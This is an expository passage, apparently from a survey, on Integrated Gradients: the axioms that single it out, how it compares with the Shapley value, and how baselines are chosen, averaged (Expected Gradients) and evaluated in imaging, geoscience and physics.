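An axiom called non-decreasing positivity fixes this by excluding the detour. It requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, it leaves only averages of monotone path methods.

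The proof adapts Friedman's theorem. A smooth function on a bounded region has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function gives a sum that never decreases. After the baseline is shifted to zero, Friedman's theorem applies to this sum. By linearity, subtracting the attributions of the added function then leaves those of the original function. The result extends to ReLU networks if almost none of the paths' length lies on kinks.

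The new axiom would be too strict inside a network, though it looks harmless for input features. As an image moves along the straight line from the baseline, an internal neuron's activation can rise and fall several times. Conductance integrates gradients along the path that these activations follow, and the paper notes that this path need not be monotone.

### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

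Symmetry preservation applies only to features with equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. As Lerma and Lucas point out, it forces these features to move together along the path but doesn't constrain the rest. With a black baseline, for example, it does not determine how two pixels of different brightness should move relative to each other.

Their own example of a curved path is supposed to be monotone but isn't always. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), its first coordinate is 4t² − 3t, which drops below 0 before it rises to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a cleaner example for features between 0 and 1:

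γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Each feature moves steadily from its baseline value to its input value, at a pace that depends on the distance between the two values. Features with the same start and end values therefore stay equal throughout, which preserves symmetry. Features that cover different distances move at different paces, so the path bends.

For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, ½), the path is (t, ½t^¼), which gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. The straight line gives 0.25 to each. Both sets of attributions are complete, and both methods satisfy every axiom in the 2017 argument.

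A stronger form of symmetry still does not single out Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that swapping the values of two interchangeable features swaps their attributions. A method can meet this requirement by using a path with a corner for one particular baseline and input, the mirror-image path when the two features' values are swapped in both, and the straight line everywhere else.

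Affine scale invariance does close the gap. By changing units and zero points, a user can turn any baseline into (0, …, 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, …, 1). The axiom requires the path to keep its shape under these changes, so one path determines all the others. On that path every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1, and symmetry forces them all to move together along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal into a different straight line, but it can't bend it. (A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input simply stays put on a monotone path.)

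Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path because of it. That seems right as practical advice, but it means choosing the path for its simplicity, whereas the axioms were supposed to determine the choice.

### Characterisations that hold

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four sets of assumptions sufficient to single out Integrated Gradients, and restate a fifth result on products. The main ones are:

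| Methods compared | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods using one monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, on analytic functions | A rule for dividing products, continuity under Taylor approximation |

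The theorems apply only where the Integrated Gradients attributions exist. Analytic functions match their Taylor series around every point, which excludes ReLU networks. For these networks, symmetric monotonicity must be either combined with non-decreasing positivity or restated in terms of small finite changes.

If a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ and the input (1, 3), the attributions total 64, so the features must get 16 and 48. The principle is natural when the features are amounts of money that investors put into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural in machine learning, and it is hard to see why someone undecided about the method would accept it for pixels.

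Symmetric monotonicity is easier to defend. It concerns a feature's attribution per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the slope of F in feature i is nowhere greater than the slope of G in feature j, then feature i's attribution per unit in F must not exceed feature j's in G. It follows that if the two slopes are equal everywhere, the attributions per unit must be equal too.

For example, take F = x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the attributions must sum to 3. The slope of F in x₂ is x₁², which is also the slope of G = x₁³/3 in x₁. Since G depends only on x₁, completeness and dummy give x₁ all of G's change, which is ⅓ for a move of one unit. In F, x₂ must therefore also get ⅓ per unit. It moves three units, so its attribution is 1, and completeness leaves 2 for x₁. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions. The general proof applies this argument to products of powers,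 then approximates other functions with polynomials.

The characterisation by products starts from the result of such calculations. It requires that when a function is a product of powers of the features, each measured from the baseline, the features share the total in proportion to their exponents. The continuity condition extends this rule to other functions through their Taylor series. The result is a useful description of Integrated Gradients, but a weak argument for the method, because the rule for products already contains most of the conclusion.

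All but the first of the characterisations in the table start from methods of any form and derive the straight line, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they write that every one of them fixes the path in advance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method. No cost-sharing method satisfies every desirable axiom, and they suspect the same is true of attribution. They treat the more specific axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is preferable.

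### The Shapley value

The strongest alternative to Integrated Gradients is the Shapley value, which satisfies completeness, non-decreasing positivity and all five axioms in the first table. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. The score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Under the Shapley value, changing the first feature leaves the minimum at 0 and changing the second raises it to 1, whichever order is used, so each feature gets ½ on average.

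Which result fits better depends on the question. At the input, a small change in x₂ has no effect and a small decrease in x₁ lowers the score, so x₁ is what limits the score. Yet setting x₂ back to 0 would remove the whole score, which is hard to reconcile with giving x₂ an attribution of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

The Shapley value has its own uniqueness theorem, from 1953, with axioms that sound almost the same: completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The two theorems don't conflict, because their symmetry axioms apply in different cases. Shapley's depends only on the scores with each feature at either its baseline or its input value. In this example, switching either feature alone to its input value leaves the score at 0, so the two are interchangeable and must get equal shares. The 2017 symmetry axiom does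 not apply, because the features' input values differ (1 and 3).

Only the more specialised axioms exclude the Shapley value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the Shapley value gives the features 19 and 45, whereas proportionality requires 16 and 48. For x₁²x₂ at the same point, it gives each feature 1.5, which violates symmetric monotonicity.

Other axioms would exclude Integrated Gradients instead. Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz stability, which requires that a small change in the input cause at most a proportionately small change in the attributions. For the minimum of two features, as for max(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients moves all the credit from one feature to the other when the input crosses the diagonal, while the Shapley value still gives each feature half. With a fixed baseline, a stable score is enough to make the Shapley value stable, because it only adds and subtracts scores, but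 it is not enough for Integrated Gradients. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Integrated Gradients is stable if the gradient changes at a limited rate, and it can be unstable in networks with ReLU or max functions.

In practice, the amount of computation often decides which method people use. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Needing less computation is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients, but it is unrelated to the axioms.

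### Axioms proposed since 2025

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that once a user has fixed a smooth path, axioms determine how credit is divided along it. Let hᵢ(t) be feature i's term in the chain rule, the rate at which the feature changes the score at each point of the path. They assume that a feature's attribution depends on the function only through this rate, and that for each such rate there is another function with the same rate for feature i and a rate of 0 for all the others. In that second function, the other features get nothing by the dummy axiom, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change in the score, which is the integral of hᵢ. Since its attribution depends only on hᵢ, feature i must get the same integral in the original function.

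The second assumption can fail if the path crosses itself, but it holds for the straight line when the class of functions is rich enough. The theorem supports the integral in every path method equally, so it gives no reason to prefer the straight line. Zhang and colleagues choose their path by a separate principle, taken from optimal transport theory.

One method gives up even dummy, perhaps the least controversial axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict from gene activity. Some genes regulate others, so a model may rely on a regulated gene when biologists want to find the regulator. Suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ because x₁ causes it, and the model is F = x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The causal method gives 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, even though the model never uses x₁.

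Both results satisfy completeness. The Dummy axiom suits someone who wants to know what the model uses, but not someone who wants to trace the prediction to its causes in the world. On synthetic data with known causes, Michiels and colleagues found that their attributions matched the true effects about as well as a causal version of the Shapley value, with far less computation. However, their method requires the user to supply the causal graph, which Integrated Gradients does not need.

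A proposed axiom can also ask for too much. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, want to stop large positive and negative attributions from cancelling. Their axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the score:

|A₁| + … + |Aₙ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|

They state that a path method satisfies this exactly when its path is a geodesic, meaning a shortest path when distance is measured by how much the score changes. A linear function is a counterexample. For F = x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the straight line is a geodesic because the score rises steadily along it. The slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the score changes by only 1.

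More generally, a method that satisfies both completeness and the new axiom can never give one feature a positive attribution and another a negative one. For example, it could not show that a patient's age raised a predicted risk while a treatment lowered it. Salek and Enguehard also repeat the 2017 claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, but the curved path above is a counterexample.

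### What uniqueness would settle

If a reader accepts every axiom in one of the valid characterisations, Integrated Gradients is the only acceptable way to divide F(x) − F(x′) for a given score, input and baseline. The theorem does not help to choose the baseline, because every axiom takes it as given. Affine scale invariance changes the baseline's numerical values, but only by expressing the same reference point in other units.

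Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are ½ and ½. From (1, 0), they are 0 and 1. The model and input are the same, the attributions sum to 1 in both cases, and both sets satisfy every axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies. Choosing between them requires deciding what it means for x₁ to be absent, and the axioms give no basis for that choice.

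## What the baseline stands for

Sarpong and Commey sum up the baseline's role in Integrated Gradients as "Compared to what?" Because of completeness, the attributions explain why the model gives the input x the score F(x) instead of F(x′), its score for the baseline x′.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the comparison with a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. Someone who says that ice caused a crash has in mind the same drive on a dry road. An attribution method likewise needs a baseline input from which the cause is absent.

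Linear models need a baseline too. If a linear model adds 0.01 to the risk for each year of age, an 80-year-old's age accounts for 0.1 relative to a 70-year-old and 0.8 relative to a newborn, and both figures are correct. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, a common practice, amounts to choosing the newborn as the baseline. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a paper on explaining neural networks in geoscience, concludes that the need for a baseline comes from the attribution task itself, however simple the model.

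### Missingness

The baseline has to represent missingness, the absence of a feature. Absence is easy to define in cost sharing, where an employee who makes no telephone calls has a demand of zero and adds nothing to the bill. It is equally clear in game theory, where a player either joins a group or stays out of it.

A neural network needs a number in every input position, so the user can't leave a pixel out, and any number that takes its place is a colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example of the same problem, a model that uses a patient's blood sugar. An all-zero baseline sets the blood sugar to zero, which would be fatal, so it doesn't represent a missing measurement.

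### Two requirements and a warning

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly F(x). They also ask that it carry no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input.

They explain the need for the second requirement with an adversarial example, an input altered very slightly to fool a network. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. It then meets the first requirement as a baseline for a photograph of an elephant. But the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is now the difference between the two photographs, so the outline of the microscope can appear in the attributions for the elephant.

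Requiring "no signal" also leaves more than one possible baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, but they acknowledge that an image of random noise contains no objects either.

The near-zero requirement concerns how people read the attributions and has no effect on their values. Adding a constant to the score changes which baselines meet it but leaves every gradient, and so every attribution, unchanged. For the same baseline, a model that predicts temperature might output 0 in degrees Celsius and 273 in kelvins. Probabilities have a natural zero, but a two-class model's probabilities sum to 1, so no baseline can score near zero for both classes.

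Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the near-zero requirement. Their main example is DETR, a model that finds objects in an image and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. DETR returns boxes and class scores even for a completely black image. A coordinate of zero is just the origin of the coordinate system and does not indicate absence. Finding an input that makes the outputs zero would mean working backwards through the network, which Cui and Fan consider almost impossible.

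They think the requirement looked workable in 2017 because softmax pushes the probabilities of most classes close to zero. Their rule is to choose the baseline by looking only at the input, and then to explain the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. This fits completeness, which holds whatever the baseline's score.

### Three baselines that all score zero

A small function is enough to show how little the near-zero test settles. An electric current heats a wire at a rate equal to the resistance times the square of the current:

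F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂²

Here x₁ is the resistance in ohms, x₂ is the current in amperes and F is the heat in watts. At the input (1, 1), the wire gives off 1 watt. The slopes are ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂² and ∂F/∂x₂ = 2x₁x₂.

- From the baseline (0, 0), the straight line is (α, α). The slope for the resistance is α², which averages ⅓, and the slope for the current is 2α², which averages ⅔. Each feature changes by 1, so these averages are the attributions.
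- From (0, 1), the line is (α, 1). The slope for the resistance is 1 throughout, so the resistance gets 1. The current does not change, so it gets 0.
- From (1, 0), the line is (1, α). The resistance does not change, so it gets 0. The slope for the current is 2α, which averages 1, so the current gets 1.

| Baseline | What it describes | F(x′) | Resistance | Current | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
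| (0, 0) | No resistance and no current | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | The same current in a wire without resistance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | The same wire with the current switched off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three baselines score exactly 0 and give complete attributions, so neither test gives a reason to choose among them. The last row suits someone asking why the wire warms up when the current comes on, while the middle row suits someone thinking of replacing the wire with a superconductor.

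Many other baselines also give an output of 0, because F is 0 whenever either feature is 0. A baseline of (a, 0) gives the resistance (1 − a)/3, and a baseline of (0, b) gives it (1 + b + b²)/3, with the rest of the watt going to the current. As a falls from 1 to 0 and b then rises from 0 to 1, the resistance's share rises continuously from 0 to 1, so every division of the watt between the two features comes from some baseline where F is 0. Attributions can also be negative. With a baseline of (4, 0), a wire of 4 ohms with no current, the resistance gets −1 and the current gets 2.

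The no-signal requirement favours (0, 0) only if zero resistance counts as an absence of signal, but zero resistance is a rare and striking property for a wire.

### Features that match the baseline

In the last two rows of the table, one feature gets an attribution of 0 only because it matches its baseline value, which makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero. With the baseline (1, 0), the resistance gets 0 even though removing it would stop the heating. An attribution of exactly 0 can therefore mean either that the model ignores the feature or only that the feature equals its baseline value.

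With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a photograph of a killer whale that the network classifies correctly, but the attributions do not highlight the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another uniform colour, pixels of that colour get 0 instead. Pixels close to the baseline colour are also affected, because a small difference from the baseline shrinks the attribution unless the slope is steep.

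The blood-sugar example has the same problem. Suppose the model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, although it is the reason the patient is at risk.

No living patient has a blood sugar reading of 0, and using 0 as the baseline can mislead even when the patient's own reading is realistic. Suppose the predicted risk falls steadily as blood sugar rises from zero to the healthy range, whatever the patient's other values. A dangerously low reading is still above zero, so the slope of the risk with respect to blood sugar is negative all along the path, and so is the attribution. The low reading would appear to protect the patient. It does lower the predicted risk relative to a reading of zero, but a doctor would want a comparison with a healthy reading.

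The article also gives the defence that this blindness follows from what a baseline means. If black stands for absence, a black pixel is an absent feature, and a method should not give credit to absent features. On this view the formula is right, and any fault lies in the choice of baseline value. Black represents absence reasonably well in a photograph of fireworks at night, but poorly in one of a killer whale, where black pixels are part of the animal.

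Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how this blindness can be useful. A rejected loan applicant can finish high school but cannot become younger, so attributing the rejection to age is of little help. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets 0, and the method divides the whole difference in score among features the applicant can change. Their argument concerns a version of the Shapley value that uses a baseline, but the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives Integrated Gradients the same property. The applicant still can't read the attributions as predictions of what a small change would do, because the impossibility theorem applies to any baseline.

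### What zero means after normalisation

Developers usually rescale the inputs before training a network, often by standardising each feature: subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. An all-zero baseline then represents an input with every feature at its training mean, rather than at zero in its original units.

If pixel intensities run from 0 for black to 1 for white, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, standardising turns black into −1.8. An all-zero baseline is then a medium grey image, and pixels of that grey get no attribution. Software that uses zeros by default will therefore compare a photograph with black or with grey, depending on whether the project standardised its inputs. For blood sugar, standardising improves the zero baseline, because zero then stands for the average patient's reading instead of a fatal one.

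*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos in weather research. In the original units, the all-zero state is an equilibrium that the system never visits once it has settled into its usual behaviour. After standardising, zero is the system's average state, which is often a sensible reference in weather and climate research, where people already describe conditions as departures from an average. But Higgs and colleagues warn that the average may also be a state that never occurs.

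### Shifted inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used this dependence on encoding to criticize attribution methods. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

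The second network needed no training. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights w and adds a constant b, its bias. If m is the shift, replacing b with b − w·m cancels it:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks give the same output and gradient for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

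The plain gradient met the requirement, and gradient × input did not. Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both networks when the baseline was a black image, made by setting every pixel to the lowest value in the data. With an all-zero baseline the attributions differed, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. A pixel in a white stroke has the value 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so in the second it does not differ from the baseline and the method attributes nothing to the digit itself.

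The researchers then found shifts that distorted the attributions even with a black baseline. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. In the last experiment, they calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The attributions for the digit then showed a cat. A cat is easy to notice in the explanation of a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and text, where a similar distortion could go unnoticed.

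One reply uses affine scale invariance, which Sundararajan and Najmi define for changes applied to both the input and the baseline. If the input becomes x + m and the baseline becomes x′ + m, their difference is still x − x′. The second network's gradient at each point of the shifted path equals the first network's gradient at the corresponding point of the original path. The attributions are therefore identical for any shift, including the checkerboard and the cat.

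*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that the original experiment compared the two baselines unfairly, because the black baseline shifted with the data while the zero baseline stayed fixed. The paper reports a rerun in which the zero baseline was shifted by the same amount as the digits, and the explanation no longer changed.

The reply successfully defends the formula, because Kindermans and colleagues had compared the same digit with two different reference images, which should give different attributions. Their experiment still shows the risk of rules such as "all zeros" or "the lowest pixel value", which can produce different images under different encodings. The safe procedure is to choose the baseline in the original units, as an image that a person could look at, and then preprocess it in the same way as the input.

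### One neutral baseline or one for each question

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, most deep networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral. There is a good case for finding it once and using it for every input, because attributions are then easier to compare and users can't try one baseline after another until they like the result.

Cui and Fan allow any baseline, including a second photograph, but prefer an all-zero image when the aim is to explain a single input. They argue that people who describe a picture implicitly compare it with a black one. This is hard to believe when the subject is itself black, such as a black cat in the snow.

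The case for choosing a new baseline for each question comes largely from geoscience. *Carefully choose the baseline* tests a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. Higgs and colleagues describe what happened when the baseline changed:

| Baseline | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | Broad attributions across the tropics and subtropics |
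| Average map for 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Attributions mainly on land and midlatitude oceans |
| Map for 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025 by 0.3 °C? | Small attributions that do not highlight the El Niño cycle |

A climate scientist could reasonably ask any of these questions, and nothing about the network makes one of them the right choice. The same holds for the heated wire. Weather forecasting has no obvious neutral state either. Higgs and colleagues mention the long-term average for the day, a reference forecast and another run of the same forecasting system as possible baselines. They recommend choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution.

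The second view seems partly right, because a neutral baseline answers one particular question: why the model gives this output rather than the one it gives for an empty input. That question suits an image classifier if users can agree on what an empty image looks like, but it isn't the only reasonable one. A photograph of a microscope represents absence poorly, but it is a fair baseline for explaining why the network classified one picture as an elephant and another as a microscope. In that case, the outline of the microscope belongs in the explanation.

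This freedom also makes it easier to mislead people. The baseline that helps the loan applicant has the same age as the applicant, so age gets an attribution of 0 even if the model penalises older applicants heavily. A lender could show the same attributions to an auditor as evidence that age plays no part in the decision. The auditor would need a baseline with a different age to see the effect of age, but could not tell from the attributions alone which age the lender had used.

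Sundararajan and Najmi accept that choosing a baseline and keeping it in mind is extra work for the user, and that sometimes no single choice is compelling. In those cases, they suggest averaging the attributions over baselines drawn at random from a distribution. The user then has to choose the distribution, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether averaging only postpones the problem.

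## Baselines in use and how they have been compared

Settling on a question does not yet supply numbers for the baseline. For images, signals and tables, most users pick from a short list:

| Baseline | Construction | What absence means | Typical artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or zero | Every feature at 0 | No light or no signal | Dark parts of an object get little or nothing |
| Mean | Every feature at its average over the training data | Nothing unusual | Features near their average get little |
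| Blur | A heavily smoothed copy of the input | No detail | Edges stand out and even areas fade |
| Uniform noise | A random value from the valid range for each pixel | No structure | Speckle where the random value is close to the pixel's own |
| Gaussian noise | The input plus random noise, cut off at the ends of the valid range | Uncertainty about the exact values | The signs of the attributions follow the noise |
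| Maximum distance | Each pixel at whichever end of the range is farther away | The opposite of the input | The object stays visible in the baseline |
| Maximum entropy | An input for which the classifier's probabilities are as even as possible | No evidence for any class | Traces of whatever pattern the search for it produced |
| Another class | Real examples with a different label | The other class | Features that the classes share get little |

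*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes the maximum distance baseline, which sets each pixel to the value farthest from its own, to try to avoid blindness to the baseline's colour. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value by at least half the range, but the sign of the difference can jump. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.51 has a baseline of 0 and a difference of +0.51, while a neighbour at 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and a difference of −0.51. The two pixels are almost the same grey but enter the formula with opposite signs. The baseline also preserves the outline of the object, because bright areas turn black and dark areas turn white, so it does not represent a lack of information.

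A blurred image is closer to what people mean by missing detail. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large at edges and close to 0 in areas of even colour. If a network recognises lemons by their yellow skin, a blurred baseline will tend to hide that, because a blurred lemon is still yellow.

A noise baseline is not tied to one colour, but the attributions from a single random image depend on the values drawn. With uniform noise on a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel has a one in ten chance of a baseline value within 0.05 of its own, and it then gets almost no attribution. With Gaussian noise ε around the input, the baseline is x + ε, so the factor of input minus baseline is −εᵢ. A pixel whose brightness raises the score then gets a positive attribution if the noise darkened it and a negative one if the noise brightened it.

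*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* uses a baseline to which the network assigns every class the same probability, instead of a fixed colour. With 1,000 classes, that probability is 0.001, so the attributions add up to almost the whole probability of the predicted class. However, many different inputs can produce an even output. A search that starts from the photograph might stop at an image that looks nearly the same, which would have the same problem as the microscope altered to score zero for "elephant".

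Tables and signals have no obvious counterpart to a black image. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, give three objections to using the zero vector as a baseline in particle physics. Some measured quantities can never be 0, an angle of 0 is a definite direction, and a collision with every feature at 0 is not a physical event. The mean can also be an impossible value when a feature is categorical. If a table codes home ownership as 0 or 1, the mean might be 0.4, a value no applicant can have.

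The problem is worse when the features are not measurements. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) work with microscope slides of tissue. These slides are so large that pathology software cuts them into patches and uses a separate network to convert each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Zero has no agreed meaning in an embedding, the mean is biased towards the more common class, and a randomly chosen patch may come from the same class as the slide. Vu and colleagues therefore take the baseline from the opposite class, so the baseline for a slide with a tumour comes from patches of slides without one. One of their datasets has three subtypes of kidney cancer, which means also choosing what counts as the opposite class.

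### Expected Gradients

The accidents of one random baseline suggest drawing many and averaging the results. Expected Gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed, does this for a whole distribution of baselines D, usually the training data. Its definition is a double expectation:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − X′ᵢ) × ∂F(X′ + α(x − X′))/∂xᵢ]

Expected Gradients averages over baselines X′ drawn from D and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For any one baseline, averaging over α gives the Integrated Gradients integral, so Expected Gradients is the average of Integrated Gradients over D. A missing pixel could then have any value that occurs in the data, rather than always being black or grey.

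In practice, the computer estimates both averages together from k random draws:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂F(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ

Each draw pairs one baseline x′⁽ʲ⁾ with one position α⁽ʲ⁾ and computes one gradient, so 500 draws need as many gradients as Integrated Gradients with a single baseline and 500 steps. Computing the full integral for 200 baselines, with 50 steps per baseline, would take 10,000 gradients.

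Completeness carries over by averaging. For each baseline the attributions sum to F(x) − F(X′), so

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(X′)]

The attributions sum to the score for this input minus the average score over the baseline distribution. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and predicts each about as often as it occurs, the average probability of any class is about 0.001, so the distribution meets the near-zero requirement without a search for a suitable image. With two equally common classes, the average is about ½, which does not meet it.

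Averaging over baselines does not always remove blindness to the baseline value. For a linear model, Expected Gradients gives feature i the attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − E[X′ᵢ]), the same as Integrated Gradients with the mean as its baseline, so a feature at its average value still gets 0. The two methods differ only when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a model computes a patient's risk from blood sugar as (x − 5)², where 5 is a healthy reading, and the training data contain the readings 3, 5 and 7 equally often. The mean reading is 5, which has a risk of 0, but the average risk is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67.

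| Patient's reading | Risk | Attribution with the mean reading as baseline | Attribution from Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |

With the mean baseline, the healthy patient's blood sugar reading has an attribution of zero because that reading equals the baseline value. With Expected Gradients, its attribution is −2.67 because a healthy reading puts this patient's risk below the average.

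Expected Gradients converges more slowly than Integrated Gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the running sum of the attributions for both methods and shows that, with the same number of samples, Expected Gradients ends up further from its target. The one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows why. With 0 as the only baseline and 2 as the input, a random draw gives 2 if α is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, the correct attribution, but the draws have a standard deviation of 1. After 500 draws the typical error is 1/√500, about 0.045, while 500 evenly spaced points miss by at most 0.004. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many random draws, and differences between the baselines usually add to the error.

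Expected Gradients with Gaussian noise around the input also resembles SmoothGrad, the method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input averages this quantity over the noise ε:

(xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

Putting the baseline x + ε into Expected Gradients gives

−εᵢ × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ

The article omits the minus sign, which does not affect its pictures because they show absolute values. It calls the methods quite similar. It also suggests that SmoothGrad's maps may look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on a single pixel in a group.

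The likeness is closer in form than in substance. For a linear model, SmoothGrad times the input averages to βᵢxᵢ, whereas −εᵢβᵢ averages to 0. Completeness requires that 0, since noise centred on the input leaves a linear model's average score unchanged. Expected Gradients with this baseline therefore measures only how the score bends around the input, plus sampling error. Where the network is nearly linear, the sampling error for each pixel is proportional to its slope, so a map of absolute values could look like a rough gradient map even though the exact attributions are near 0. (Cutting the noise off at black and white shifts its average for very dark and very bright pixels, and for those the terms do not fully cancel.)

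The training data are a less arbitrary source of baselines than noise, because supervised learning already assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution. But the user still has to choose which training examples to include. Using all of them helps explain why an input scores above average, while using examples of one class helps explain what distinguishes the input from that class.

### Comparisons between baselines

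An early comparison, in the same 2020 article, used Inception V4 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The researchers computed attributions with each baseline, using 500 samples, and then replaced the pixels that had the largest attributions with either the mean colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. In this deletion test, a faster fall in the score is supposed to indicate better attributions. The training data and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

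A variant of the test replaced a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the objects in the photographs tend to be near the centre. The researchers were cautious about both results because constant baselines converge with fewer samples than distributions do, so using 500 samples for each did not make the comparison fair, and because the widths of the blur and the Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary.

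Bardhan and colleagues compared a zero-vector baseline with averaging attributions over baselines taken from real examples. Their network separates simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark (the signal) from ten kinds of ordinary collision (the background). For the averaged version, they computed Integrated Gradients attributions against 200 background events, 20 of each kind, and took the mean. They did this for 5,000 signal events, ranked the features, and trained new networks on only the top k.

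Features chosen with the averaged baseline gave more accurate networks than those chosen with the zero vector until k reached about 15. Accuracy had levelled off by about 12 features. Weighting the backgrounds by how often they occur at the collider helped slightly more than weighting them equally. Both kinds of baseline ranked the total momentum across the beam first, so the difference came from lower-ranked features.

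This test needs no replacement values because the new networks have only k inputs. But it measures how useful the features are for the task, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. An attribution method could correctly identify that feature, yet a new model trained without it would do almost as well using the other. The physics result is therefore good evidence that the averaged baseline is useful for selecting features, but weaker evidence that it explains the network faithfully.

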